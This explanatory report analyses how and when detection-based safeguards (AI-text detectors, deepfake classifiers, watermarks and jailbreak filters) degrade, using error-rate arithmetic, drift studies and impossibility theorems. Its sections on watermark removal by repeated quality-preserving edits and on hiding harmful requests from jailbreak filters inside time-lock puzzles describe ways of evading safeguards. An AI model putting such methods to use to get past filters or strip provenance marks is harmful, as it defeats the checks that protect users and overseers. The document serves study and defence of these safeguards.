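# Forecasting when detection-based AI safeguards stop working

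## What detection-based safeguards are and how their failure is measured

A detection-based safeguard is a protection that works only if a program recognises the thing it is meant to stop or label. Universities and journals run such programs to find text written by AI models. Online platforms use them to look for synthetic photographs and video, and AI companies use them to catch people who ask a model for help with weapons. The program, called a detector, gives each item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. If the detector misses an item, the safeguard doesn't reject the paper, label the video or refuse the request.

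The law has also started to rely on detectors. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in Europe to make its output detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission.

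Detectors go out of date as new AI models arrive, people's writing habits change with them, and some people work hard to evade detection. Anyone who bases a rule on a detector wants to know how long it will keep working, and much of the confusion over that question comes from people meaning different things by "stopped working".

### The four families

Classifiers of AI text score how much a passage resembles machine writing. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good...*, describes two ways of getting the score. One is to train a program on many examples labelled human or AI, as engineers do for spam filters. The other is to use a language model to calculate how probable the exact wording is, since text that is unusually predictable to a model may well have come from that model. A teacher, an editor or a conference organiser then receives the score. *Large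 Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on every submission to one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

Classifiers of synthetic images and video do the same job on pixels, giving each picture or clip a score for "fake". The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies a fixed threshold of 0.5 to that score. Moderators, newsrooms and fact-checkers usually use these classifiers.

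A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company places in what its model generates, and the matching detector scores an item for that signal alone. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which an encoder adds an invisible pattern to the finished picture and a decoder looks for it later. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. To watermark text, the model favours certain words, and the detector calculates how likely it is that so many of them would appear by chance. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) explains both methods in plain terms. Who can act on the result depends on who has access to the detector. The Commission's Code calls for detectors to be free and open to the public in most cases, but lets companies restrict the less reliable detectors for plain text to verified experts.

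Jailbreak filters screen requests to a model, or its answers, for harmful content. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that checks the request and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. Software acts on a flag immediately, either by having the model refuse or, in the case that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes, by sending the request to a different model with less knowledge of biology.

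### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector's score may not be a probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor whose screen shows "98% AI-generated" and points out that the figure might be a rescaled model output, a percentile against some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. Scales differ widely even within one product. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, calculated the cut-off that best separated human from AI writing for each of four detectors. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on novels.

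Error rates, unlike raw scores, allow a comparison between detectors. The detection rate (statisticians say true positive rate) is the share of target items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. With a score s and a threshold τ:

detection rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | target item)

false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ | innocent item)

Lowering τ raises both rates or, at best, leaves one unchanged. A detector's detection rate therefore depends on the false positive rate its owner will accept.

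In practice the owner picks the false positive rate first. Nakajima and Mizuno took 30,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, kept them out of the training data, and set the threshold so that 1% of them would be flagged. They then counted how many AI-rewritten abstracts the detector caught. Jabarian and Imas call the chosen rate a "policy cap", and it varies widely by use. Gowal and colleagues test their watermark at 0.1%. For jailbreak filters, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most half a percentage point of false positives on one set of ordinary conversations. The later Anthropic filter flags 0.05% of real traffic. Sometimes the owner deliberately accepts more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin",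 a threshold so low that the filter blocks requests the company knows are probably fine. People who screen writing tend to want fewer false alarms, because a false accusation harms a student much more than a wrongly refused question harms a user.

Another measure, the AUROC, is popular with researchers because it needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random target item scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It equals the detection rate averaged over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where a university or a journal would want to operate, can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) criticizes AUROC for giving the same weight to parts of the curve that nobody could use. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested FastDetectGPT, a well-known public detector, on human texts that a language model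 had rewritten. Its AUROC was 0.874, but it caught only 30.8% of those texts at a 1% false positive rate.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and sets its detector to a false positive rate of 1%. The detector will wrongly flag nine of the 900 human-written essays, no matter how AI models change. Suppose also that its detection rate falls from 95% to 27% to 4%, the rounded rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured when detectors trained on older models were tested on text from newer ones.

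| Detection rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 9 | 91% | 98.6% |
| 27% | 27 | 9 | 75% | 91.8% |
| 4% | 4 | 9 | 31% | 89.5% |

In the bottom row, a student whose essay is flagged is more likely innocent than guilty. The false positive rate has not changed, so a university that checked only that number would conclude that nothing was wrong. A clean result is also almost no evidence of innocence. Of all the essays submitted, 10% are AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those that pass a detector that catches only 4% of AI-written essays.

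The last column shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. A program that flagged nothing would classify 90% of these essays correctly, making it more accurate than the detector in the bottom row.

Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are correct. If a fraction p of items are targets, the detection rate is D and the false positive rate is F, that share is pD / (pD + (1 − p)F). When D equals F, a flag gives no information about whether an item is a target. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports roughly this result for seven detectors. Set to a 5% false positive rate, they caught, on average, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the videos from each closed-source generator, about as many as random flagging would catch. The share of correct flags also depends on p, so it can change even when D and F do not. Schnell gives the example of a detector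 with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. If half the essays it checks are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, compared with about 16% if one in a hundred is.

The university could not tell from its flag counts alone that the detector was missing more AI-written essays. A fall from 104 flags one year to 13 some years later could also mean that students had given up using AI. The university can check the false positive rate by running essays from before ChatGPT through the detector. It has no such check for misses, because nobody knows which of this year's essays AI wrote. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) has this problem and gives no miss rate for its applicants. Users therefore cannot see the miss rate, which is the error rate that new AI models worsen most directly.

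The false positive rate is the more reliable of the two numbers, but only for the population on which it was measured. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded public detectors on Kazakh text. One flagged 81.4% of human passages and had an AUROC of 0.292, meaning it usually scored human text as more machine-like than machine text. Another group of detectors, with thresholds set on Kazakh human writing, kept false positives between 0.6% and 1.4% but missed much of the machine text. Editing can also raise the false positive rate. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), thresholds that flagged the intended 1% or so of unedited human documents produced additional false positives when those documents were altered in the same ways that evaders alter AI text.

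### Drift, attack and lost coverage

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the items being classified have changed, without anyone trying to evade the detector. The decline in the table above is drift. Nakajima and Mizuno gave every model the same instructions for rewriting an abstract, none of which mentioned detectors, and the newer models used different vocabulary. For images, *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, warns that new image sources, compression practices or generators can change a detector's error rates in use while its benchmark accuracy stays high.

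The way people use AI also changes over time. In the Perrone and Romano benchmark, FastDetectGPT caught 91.2% of the text that models wrote from scratch, but 30.8% when the same models rewrote a human draft. Many students and journalists polish their drafts this way without meaning to deceive anyone. If more of them do it next year, detection will get worse even if neither the detector nor any AI model changes.

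An adaptive attack is an evasion attempt designed against a particular detector. The attacker tries something, checks whether it worked and adjusts, so a detector's performance on ordinary items is weak evidence of how well it will resist such attacks. Gowal and colleagues treat surviving everyday handling, such as compression, and resisting deliberate removal as separate requirements for a watermark. They think perfect security is impossible and aim to make the important attacks difficult and expensive.

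It makes sense to measure a safeguard's failure by the effort needed to break it. Cunningham and colleagues count serious breaks per thousand attempts and the hours it took to find them. The percentage of attempts blocked would mislead on its own, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, a filter that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 will probably let at least one through when an attacker makes a few thousand.

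Loss of coverage is a separate kind of failure, because the detector may work perfectly and still miss items that never carried the signal. Srinivasan points out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, and can't control what other people generate with its model once the model is free to download. The Commission's Code also exempts very short text from watermarking. Suppose a decoder finds 99% of marked images, but only 40% of the synthetic images in circulation are marked. It then finds just under 40% of all synthetic images in circulation. If the marked share falls to 20%, it finds just under 20%, even though its detection rate in laboratory tests is still 99%. Jailbreak filters also have limited coverage. According to Anthropic, those on Claude Fable 5 look for particular subjects, including offensive hacking and a large part of biology. Harmful requests about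 other subjects are outside their scope.

The right fix depends on why the safeguard is failing. Retraining on new examples works fairly well for drift. Against an attacker, it helps only temporarily, and perhaps not for long. Retraining a watermark decoder doesn't help if the content was never watermarked.

### When a detector has expired

Forecasters also have to specify whether a detector is frozen or maintained. A frozen detector is not updated after its initial training, while a maintained detector is retrained as new AI models or attacks appear. Their performance can differ greatly over time. In the Nakajima and Mizuno tests, detectors trained on the same model they were tested against nearly always caught its rewrites, while a detector frozen at GPT-4 caught almost none from GPT-5 onward.

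A maintained detector is a series of programs released under one name. The Pangram version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested was retired on 30 September 2026, after their tests, so their error rates describe a version that customers no longer use. Maintenance can also increase false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each AI model, and flagged an abstract if any of them fired, the combination caught nearly all the AI-generated ones but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.

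A detector expires when it no longer meets the error rates its use requires. One successful evasion doesn't mean it has expired, since a detector with a 95% detection rate is already expected to miss about five in every hundred AI-written essays. Far fewer misses are acceptable in jailbreak filters, because one person with a working method might do great harm. Even for these filters, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an isolated break from a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

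Because the definition refers to a detector's use, a detector can expire for one purpose and still be adequate for another. If three in four of its flags are correct, it might be good enough for a journal that follows up a flag by asking the author, but it would be far too unreliable to justify expelling a student. The Commission's Code makes a similar distinction for forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI origin after someone has removed the marking. According to the Code, these detectors were not mature enough to meet the legal requirement when it was published, but companies may still offer them as an extra.

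The detection task also needs to be defined carefully. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting any AI involvement in a text and detecting texts that are mostly AI, and argues that the two need different measures of success. The choice can greatly change the measured error rate. In the admissions study, the false positive rate of the detector GPTZero rose tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" results as AI use and accepted lower-confidence classifications.

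In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only one of four detectors that could hold false positives to 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. It missed almost none. In September 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on rewritten abstracts. It wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 human abstracts and missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the AI ones, depending on the model. These results can both be right, because the studies used different kinds of text and different AI models, so the higher miss rates don't necessarily mean that Pangram has stopped working. Jabarian and Imas had also said that they did not expect their results to stay constant.

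A forecast that can later be marked right or wrong has to specify the task, the error rates, the adversary's effort and how the detector is maintained. If any of these is missing, the forecaster can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. One sufficiently specific forecast is that a detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites of journal abstracts will catch fewer than half of the rewrites by OpenAI's next major model, assuming that the detector is never updated, its threshold is set to give 1% false positives on abstracts from before ChatGPT, and nobody tries to evade it. A reasonable forecaster would give quite a different probability if the detector were retrained within a week of each release, or if an attacker had a month to work on evading it.

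## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

Retraining a detector works only if the items it has to separate still differ in some way that a program could find. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any possible detector of AI text can do. Their theorem holds only under certain conditions, so it does not prove that detection must always fail. The later theorems about watermarks and jailbreak filters are also conditional.

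### The ceiling on any detector

The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Schnell pictures two lotteries over all possible essays, one drawing essays with the probabilities of human writing and the other with those of an AI model. The total variation distance between them, TV for short, is the widest gap between the probabilities that the two lotteries give to any one set of essays. If 70% of AI essays and 20% of human essays fall into some set, and no other set has a wider gap, TV is 0.5. At 0 the lotteries are identical, and at 1 no essay could come from both. With m and h for the AI and human probabilities:

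TV = max over sets A of |m(A) − h(A)| = ½ Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

The proof is short. At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate D is the AI probability of that set, and its false positive rate F is the human probability of the same set. The gap between D and F can't be wider than the widest gap, so:

D ≤ F + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of D plotted against F. Since D can't exceed 1 either, the best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at F = 1 − TV, and stays there. The only part of the unit square above that curve is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area gives the theorem:

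AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.5, even the best possible detector would miss about half of AI text at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of AI text at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two distributions can overlap very little.

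Better engineering can bring a detector closer to the maximum possible accuracy but can't raise that maximum. If half of all texts are AI-written, the lowest achievable average error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. An error-free detector therefore needs a TV of exactly 1. As Schnell notes, the model could then never produce a text that a person might write.

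### Whether the distance is shrinking

The theorem is not about change over time. To get a prediction from it, Sadasivan and colleagues add the assumption that more advanced models imitate human writing more closely and so reduce TV. They ran two experiments to support this assumption.

The first experiment used an invented language with sequences of only three tokens, so the researchers could calculate TV exactly. They trained simple neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 samples of this language, and the larger networks came closer to the original language. The second experiment compared a collection of human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Real text has too many possible sequences to estimate their probabilities, so the researchers split the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group's label and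 compared the sequences of labels. The estimated TV fell as the model grew, at every sequence length they tried.

This is weak evidence for a trend. Merging thousands of tokens into five groups can only hide differences, not create them, so the method tends to underestimate TV, and the estimate could fall while the true distance stayed the same. Sadasivan and colleagues describe the true distance as extremely hard to estimate. A bigger problem is that all four models were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. Companies now further train their chatbots to follow instructions, which seems to move their prose away from human prose.

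*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) compares models before and after that second round. When Llama-3-8B, a small open model, continued a human-written passage, the detector GPTZero put the probability that the text was human at 96.7% for the untuned version and 30.3% for the tuned one. Pangram gave 98.8% and 17.1%. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), an untuned model matched human style most closely, and the oldest untuned model in the comparison also did very well. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a smaller effect in the same direction: a detector trained on eight variants of a model was least accurate on the untuned one, at 97.33%, and perfect on some of the tuned ones. So TV doesn't simply fall as models become more capable. A company could raise or lower TV in one release by changing how it tunes the model, perhaps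 without considering detection.

Measuring TV directly would settle the matter, but a classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives the rule that if a classifier achieves accuracy a on equal numbers of human and AI texts, TV is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 97.33% would therefore put TV at at least about 0.95. Low accuracy is almost no evidence that TV is small, because a better classifier might do well. In the Nakajima and Mizuno tests, for example, the detector frozen at GPT-4 had stopped working while TV was still large, since detectors trained on the newer models worked well.

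Some writers treat the limit as a forecast. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls detection a "transient phenomenon" because better model designs keep closing the gap, but it gives no date. Setting a date requires assuming a rate of decline. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text starts at 0.95, and a journal needs to catch at least half of AI text at 1% false positives, which requires a TV of at least 0.49. If each generation of models cuts TV by 10%, no detector can meet the journal's standard by the seventh generation. At 5% it takes thirteen generations, and if tuning keeps AI prose distinctive, it may never happen. Even a correct rate would give only the latest possible date, since a real detector can fail long before the ideal one does.

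### Human writing is not one distribution

Treating human writing as a single lottery is also a simplification. A university receives essays from thousands of people who write differently, and it usually doesn't know how an individual student writes. Garland applies the same inequality to each student separately. If a fraction π of students have writing within a distance δ of the AI model's, a detector with detection rate D has an average false positive rate across students of at least π(D − δ).

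In Garland's example, 10% of students produce writing within a distance of 0.05 from AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. It must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human essays on average, or 750 if 10,000 students each hand in one honest essay. Protecting every individual student limits the detector even more. If the university insists that no student face a false positive rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

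This limit would hold even if AI models never improved again. It also varies by assignment, since a 500-word summary of a set article pushes people and models towards the same wording, while a personal reflection gives them more room to differ. Garland chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledges that nobody has measured the real ones. Forecasters can still infer from the argument that a detector's useful life might differ between two courses at the same university.

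### Longer texts and more of them

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but give the detector many texts from the same source. For example, a moderator deciding whether a Twitter account is a bot can look at hundreds of its posts and combine many weak clues.

Suppose the distance for a single post is δ. There is then some set of posts that a human hits with probability p and the AI with probability p + δ. Count how many of n posts fall into that set. The expected counts differ by δn, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n, so the two counts pull apart. If the moderator puts the threshold halfway between them, a standard inequality called the Chernoff bound keeps each error rate below exp(−nδ²/2), provided the posts are independent. Hence:

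TV for n posts ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2)

The distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With enough independent samples, detection fails only if the two distributions are exactly the same.

Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a number of samples. To reach an AUROC of ε, their proof asks for:

n ≥ (1/δ²) · ln(2/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1, a single sample allows an AUROC of at most 0.595. Reaching 0.99 takes about 530 samples (100 × ln 200). Halving δ to 0.05 raises the number to about 2,120.

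The figure of 530 is a little optimistic because the proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling exactly, and for many pairs of distributions it falls short. The counting argument alone requires about 920 samples to bring both false positives and misses down to 1%. Chakraborty and colleagues count each sentence as a sample, so 920 samples is roughly 18,000 words at 20 words a sentence. A dissertation or the history of a busy social media account is long enough, but the formula gives no guarantee for a school essay of 50 sentences.

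Some differences can be detected with far fewer samples than the formula gives. If one AI sentence in ten contained a phrase that no human used, δ would again be 0.1, but 44 sentences would be enough to detect 99% of AI texts with no false positives. The number of samples needed depends on the form of the difference as well as its size, so a forecaster who knew δ exactly would still be uncertain about that number by a factor of twenty.

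Independence is the assumption most open to doubt. The sentences of an essay share a topic and an author, so each one adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences, using a number ρ to measure how strongly each sentence depends on the ones before it, from 0 for independence to 1. For ten-sentence paragraphs with δ = 0.1, their proof works only if ρ is below about 0.056, and adding more paragraphs doesn't raise that limit. Schnell notes more generally that extra text can't make the best detector worse, but that its error may not fall to zero without further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ.

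*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a theorem that does not rely on the independence assumption. As a model writes more text, the average surprise of its words, measured by the model's own probabilities, settles towards a value that those probabilities determine. Long machine texts therefore all fall into a "typical set", a vanishingly small part of all grammatical text. This supports the idea that longer texts are easier to detect. But the theorem describes only machine text, so researchers have to measure whether human writing falls outside the set.

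Detection requires longer texts when authorship is mixed. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) finds that when a share α of a machine text looks human, the effective distance falls from δ to (1 − α)δ. Because the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, a text that is half human-like needs four times as many sentences, or about 3,700 in the example above.

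In experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues found that detection improved with text length for several generators and detectors. Paraphrasing cut performance by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to detect than short ones. They also found that giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, which looks too large a gain. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81, so part of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps the same texts appearing in many of the pairs.

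For forecasting, the reply is more useful than the original theorem because it predicts which detectors will fail first. As δ shrinks, the amount of text a detector needs grows with 1/δ². Detectors for product reviews and short comments should therefore fail first, and those for whole accounts or book-length manuscripts should last longest. A forecaster could track the shortest text on which a maintained detector still meets its required error rates, which is far easier to measure than TV.

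### Removing a watermark

The ceiling on detection limits watermarks less, because the company that runs the model decides how much its output differs from ordinary text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be close to 1. Keeping it that high is difficult once someone else has the text and can edit it.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without making the output noticeably worse. The theorem doesn't cover weak watermarks, which have to survive only a specified list of changes and could still catch people who copy and paste.

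The proof rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge whether a candidate answer is as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality oracle.
- The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality intact reasonably often, and a long enough series of them can lead to any other good answer. They call the source of these changes a perturbation oracle.

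The attacker has to preserve the text's quality but not its meaning. For someone cheating on an assignment, a different essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful. In the proof, the attacker keeps making random changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting text, or therefore on the secret key that produced the watermark. The detector then flags it no more often than it flags unmarked text, which is its false positive rate. Many good answers must be unmarked, because a detector that flagged most good answers would constantly flag innocent people.

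The second assumption fails if a question has only one good answer. A watermark is also impossible in that case, because the model has no choices in which to hide a signal.

The theorem doesn't specify how many steps are enough. The running time is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the series of changes becomes independent of its starting point. This factor is 10 when g is 0.9 and 10,000 when g is 0.9999. Nobody can calculate g for the space of all good essays, so the theorem doesn't give a running time in hours or a cost in dollars.

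In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks. For each prompt, they took two different starting texts, altered one up to 1,000 times, and used language models to identify which of the two the result had come from. The models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the alterations had not erased all traces of the starting text. The best automatic judge of quality achieved an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and completeness, of only 77.4% against human ratings. Attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average, and 10.5% once people had checked that the text had kept its quality.

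The first of these tests weakens the theorem less than it seems to, because losing all resemblance to the original text is sufficient to remove a watermark but not necessary. The 10.5% is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues lowered the average detection scores of three watermarks below the usual threshold with only a slight loss of quality. But the quality scores came from GPT-4 and covered only the successful attacks.

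Zhang and colleagues also predict that both assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve, mainly because better models judge quality better. Researchers could check this by repeating the Harel-Canada tests with newer models. If the success rate after human review rises well above 10.5%, the theorem is starting to matter in practice. If it stays low, these watermarks could last for years even though the theorem is true.

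In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proved a limit for watermarks that encode a secret string of symbols in the output, when damage strikes each symbol independently. If each symbol has q possible values, no such watermark can reliably survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. For bits, q is 2 and the limit is half, because flipping each bit with probability one half turns the string into random noise. The paper also constructs codes that survive changes to any smaller fraction, so the limit is exact.

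An engineer can measure how close a particular watermark is to this limit by counting how many encoded bits an ordinary edit flips. Francati and colleagues found that cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half the bits of one advanced image watermark. The theorem doesn't predict when that watermark will stop working, but the measurement shows that it had no safety margin against a routine edit.

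### Hiding a request from a filter

A company wants its jailbreak filter to use much less computing time than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a determined user could in principle exploit this difference to get past the filter.

They rely on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. Anyone can seal a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation. One well-known design makes the solver square a huge number repeatedly, with each step depending on the last, so extra processors don't speed up the work. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it.

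Under that assumption, Ball and colleagues show that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that looks like ordinary text, which the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A slower filter could find the difference, so this problem is separate from the overlap that limits text detectors.

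Checking the model's answers as well does not always solve this. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This depends on the harm being hard to recognise. They accept that if harmful answers are easy to identify, a good output filter is easy to build. A recipe for a weapon is probably easier to recognise as harmful than their own example, a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

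Both theorems are about what some model could do. Ball and colleagues concede that their model for the first is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016, through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. That is a fair reason to take the result seriously, but a forecaster can't infer from it how likely any particular commercial model is to behave this way.

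Anthropic's two-stage filter has this gap in computing power between filter and model, although it also reads the model's answers. Based on the theorems, testers could record at each model release how many disguised requests the model understands but the filter misses. That number could rise if a company lets its next model reason for ten times as long without changing the filter.

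## How detectors of AI-written text have degraded

Text detectors have mostly failed well before reaching any mathematical limit on detection. In the best-documented cases, the detector in use had been trained on text from older models. AI writing still differed clearly from human writing, and a newly trained detector could find the difference.

The most famous early failure was a detector that was inaccurate from the start. In January 2023, two months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a free classifier for AI text. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human ones, so about three in every four flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how quickly good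 detectors degrade, so they have to look at later, better ones.

### Two ways to recognise machine text

OpenAI's program was a classifier trained on texts labelled human or AI. Such a classifier can use any difference it finds between the two groups, including patterns peculiar to the models that produced the AI texts. It may then miss text from a newer model that lacks those patterns.

Other detectors need no labelled examples and measure how probable the text is under a language model. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. DetectGPT changes a few words and measures how much less probable the text becomes, since the drop is usually larger for machine-written text. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by estimating this drop without making the changes. Binoculars compares how surprising the text is under two language models. The paper's own detector treats the word-by-word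 probabilities as a signal, like a sound wave, and uses a network trained to recognise its rhythm.

Probability-based detectors should age more slowly, since they aren't trained to recognize any particular model's text. This can be tested on EvoBench, a benchmark that Xiao Yu and colleagues released in 2025, which contains text from successive versions of the same models. When Liu and colleagues ran Binoculars on it, the AUROC averaged 0.836 across versions of GPT-4o and never changed by more than 0.032. The AUROC of a classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output in 2019 changed by as much as 0.151 across versions of GPT-4o and 0.545 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

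A detector can perform consistently over time and still be useless. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four public detectors on scientific abstracts that AI models had rewritten, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts. For the typical model, Fast-DetectGPT caught 4.3% of the rewrites, Binoculars 2.5%, and two trained classifiers less than 1%. Binoculars caught only 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest model in the test, so the models' age doesn't explain the low detection rates. These detectors were probably never good at this task.

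Liu and colleagues also found that a detector's high benchmark score can be a poor predictor of its performance on later models. They trained their detector twice, once on plain AI text and once on a much larger set that included text altered in various ways. On new text from the same eleven models, with similar alterations, the larger training set raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.979. But on EvoBench's newer models, it lowered the average AUROC for all four model families, including a drop from 0.854 to 0.815 for GPT-4o.

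### Twenty-three models and four ways of keeping up

The most detailed measurements of detector ageing come from Nakajima and Mizuno. They took 4,000 abstracts that PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, 1,000 from each of four broad fields, and had 23 model versions reduce each abstract to its key points and then write a new abstract from those points. OpenAI made 14 of the versions, Alibaba five and Meta four, and they were released between June 2023 and August 2026.

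Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors from the same small language model, each on about 3,200 human abstracts and the same number of rewrites, and set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate. The detectors differed only in which models had produced the rewrites. They chose four arrangements to match how an institution might maintain a detector.

| Training data | Situation it imitates | Share of rewrites caught |
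|---|---|---|
| The model under test | Full access to the model in advance | Median 99.9% |
| That model and all earlier ones from the same company | Retraining on the day of release | Median 99.3% |
| Only the earlier models from that company | A new model has just come out | Over 85% for 18 of 20 models, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only the company's earliest model in the study | Nobody ever updates the detector | At most 0.6% from GPT-5 onward, but 86% for Alibaba's newest |

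The third row matters most, since people start using a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it. It covers 20 models rather than 23 because each company's first model had no predecessors. The old training data was good enough for 18 of them, with results of at least 85.5%. Detection collapsed on the other two, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026.

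Neither collapse followed a visible decline. The detector caught more than 85% of the rewrites from every OpenAI release up to GPT-4.1, then missed about three quarters of those from the next release. The recovery was just as sudden. Once GPT-5's rewrites were in the training data, the detectors caught at least 85.5% of the output of every later OpenAI model. Big technical changes in the models also did less damage than might be expected. Meta switched to a different architecture for Llama 4, but detectors trained on older Llama models still caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites.

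A detector's age is also a poor guide to how well it still works. One detector frozen at GPT-4, from June 2023, was useless a little over two years later. Another, frozen at Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 after almost as long.

Detectors can also miss text from models older than the ones they were trained on. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models from the same company. In 47 pairs, the detector trained on the older model caught fewer than half of the newer model's rewrites, and in 41 pairs, the detector trained on the newer model caught fewer than half of the older model's. A journal that replaces last year's training data with this year's may therefore stop catching people who still use last year's model.

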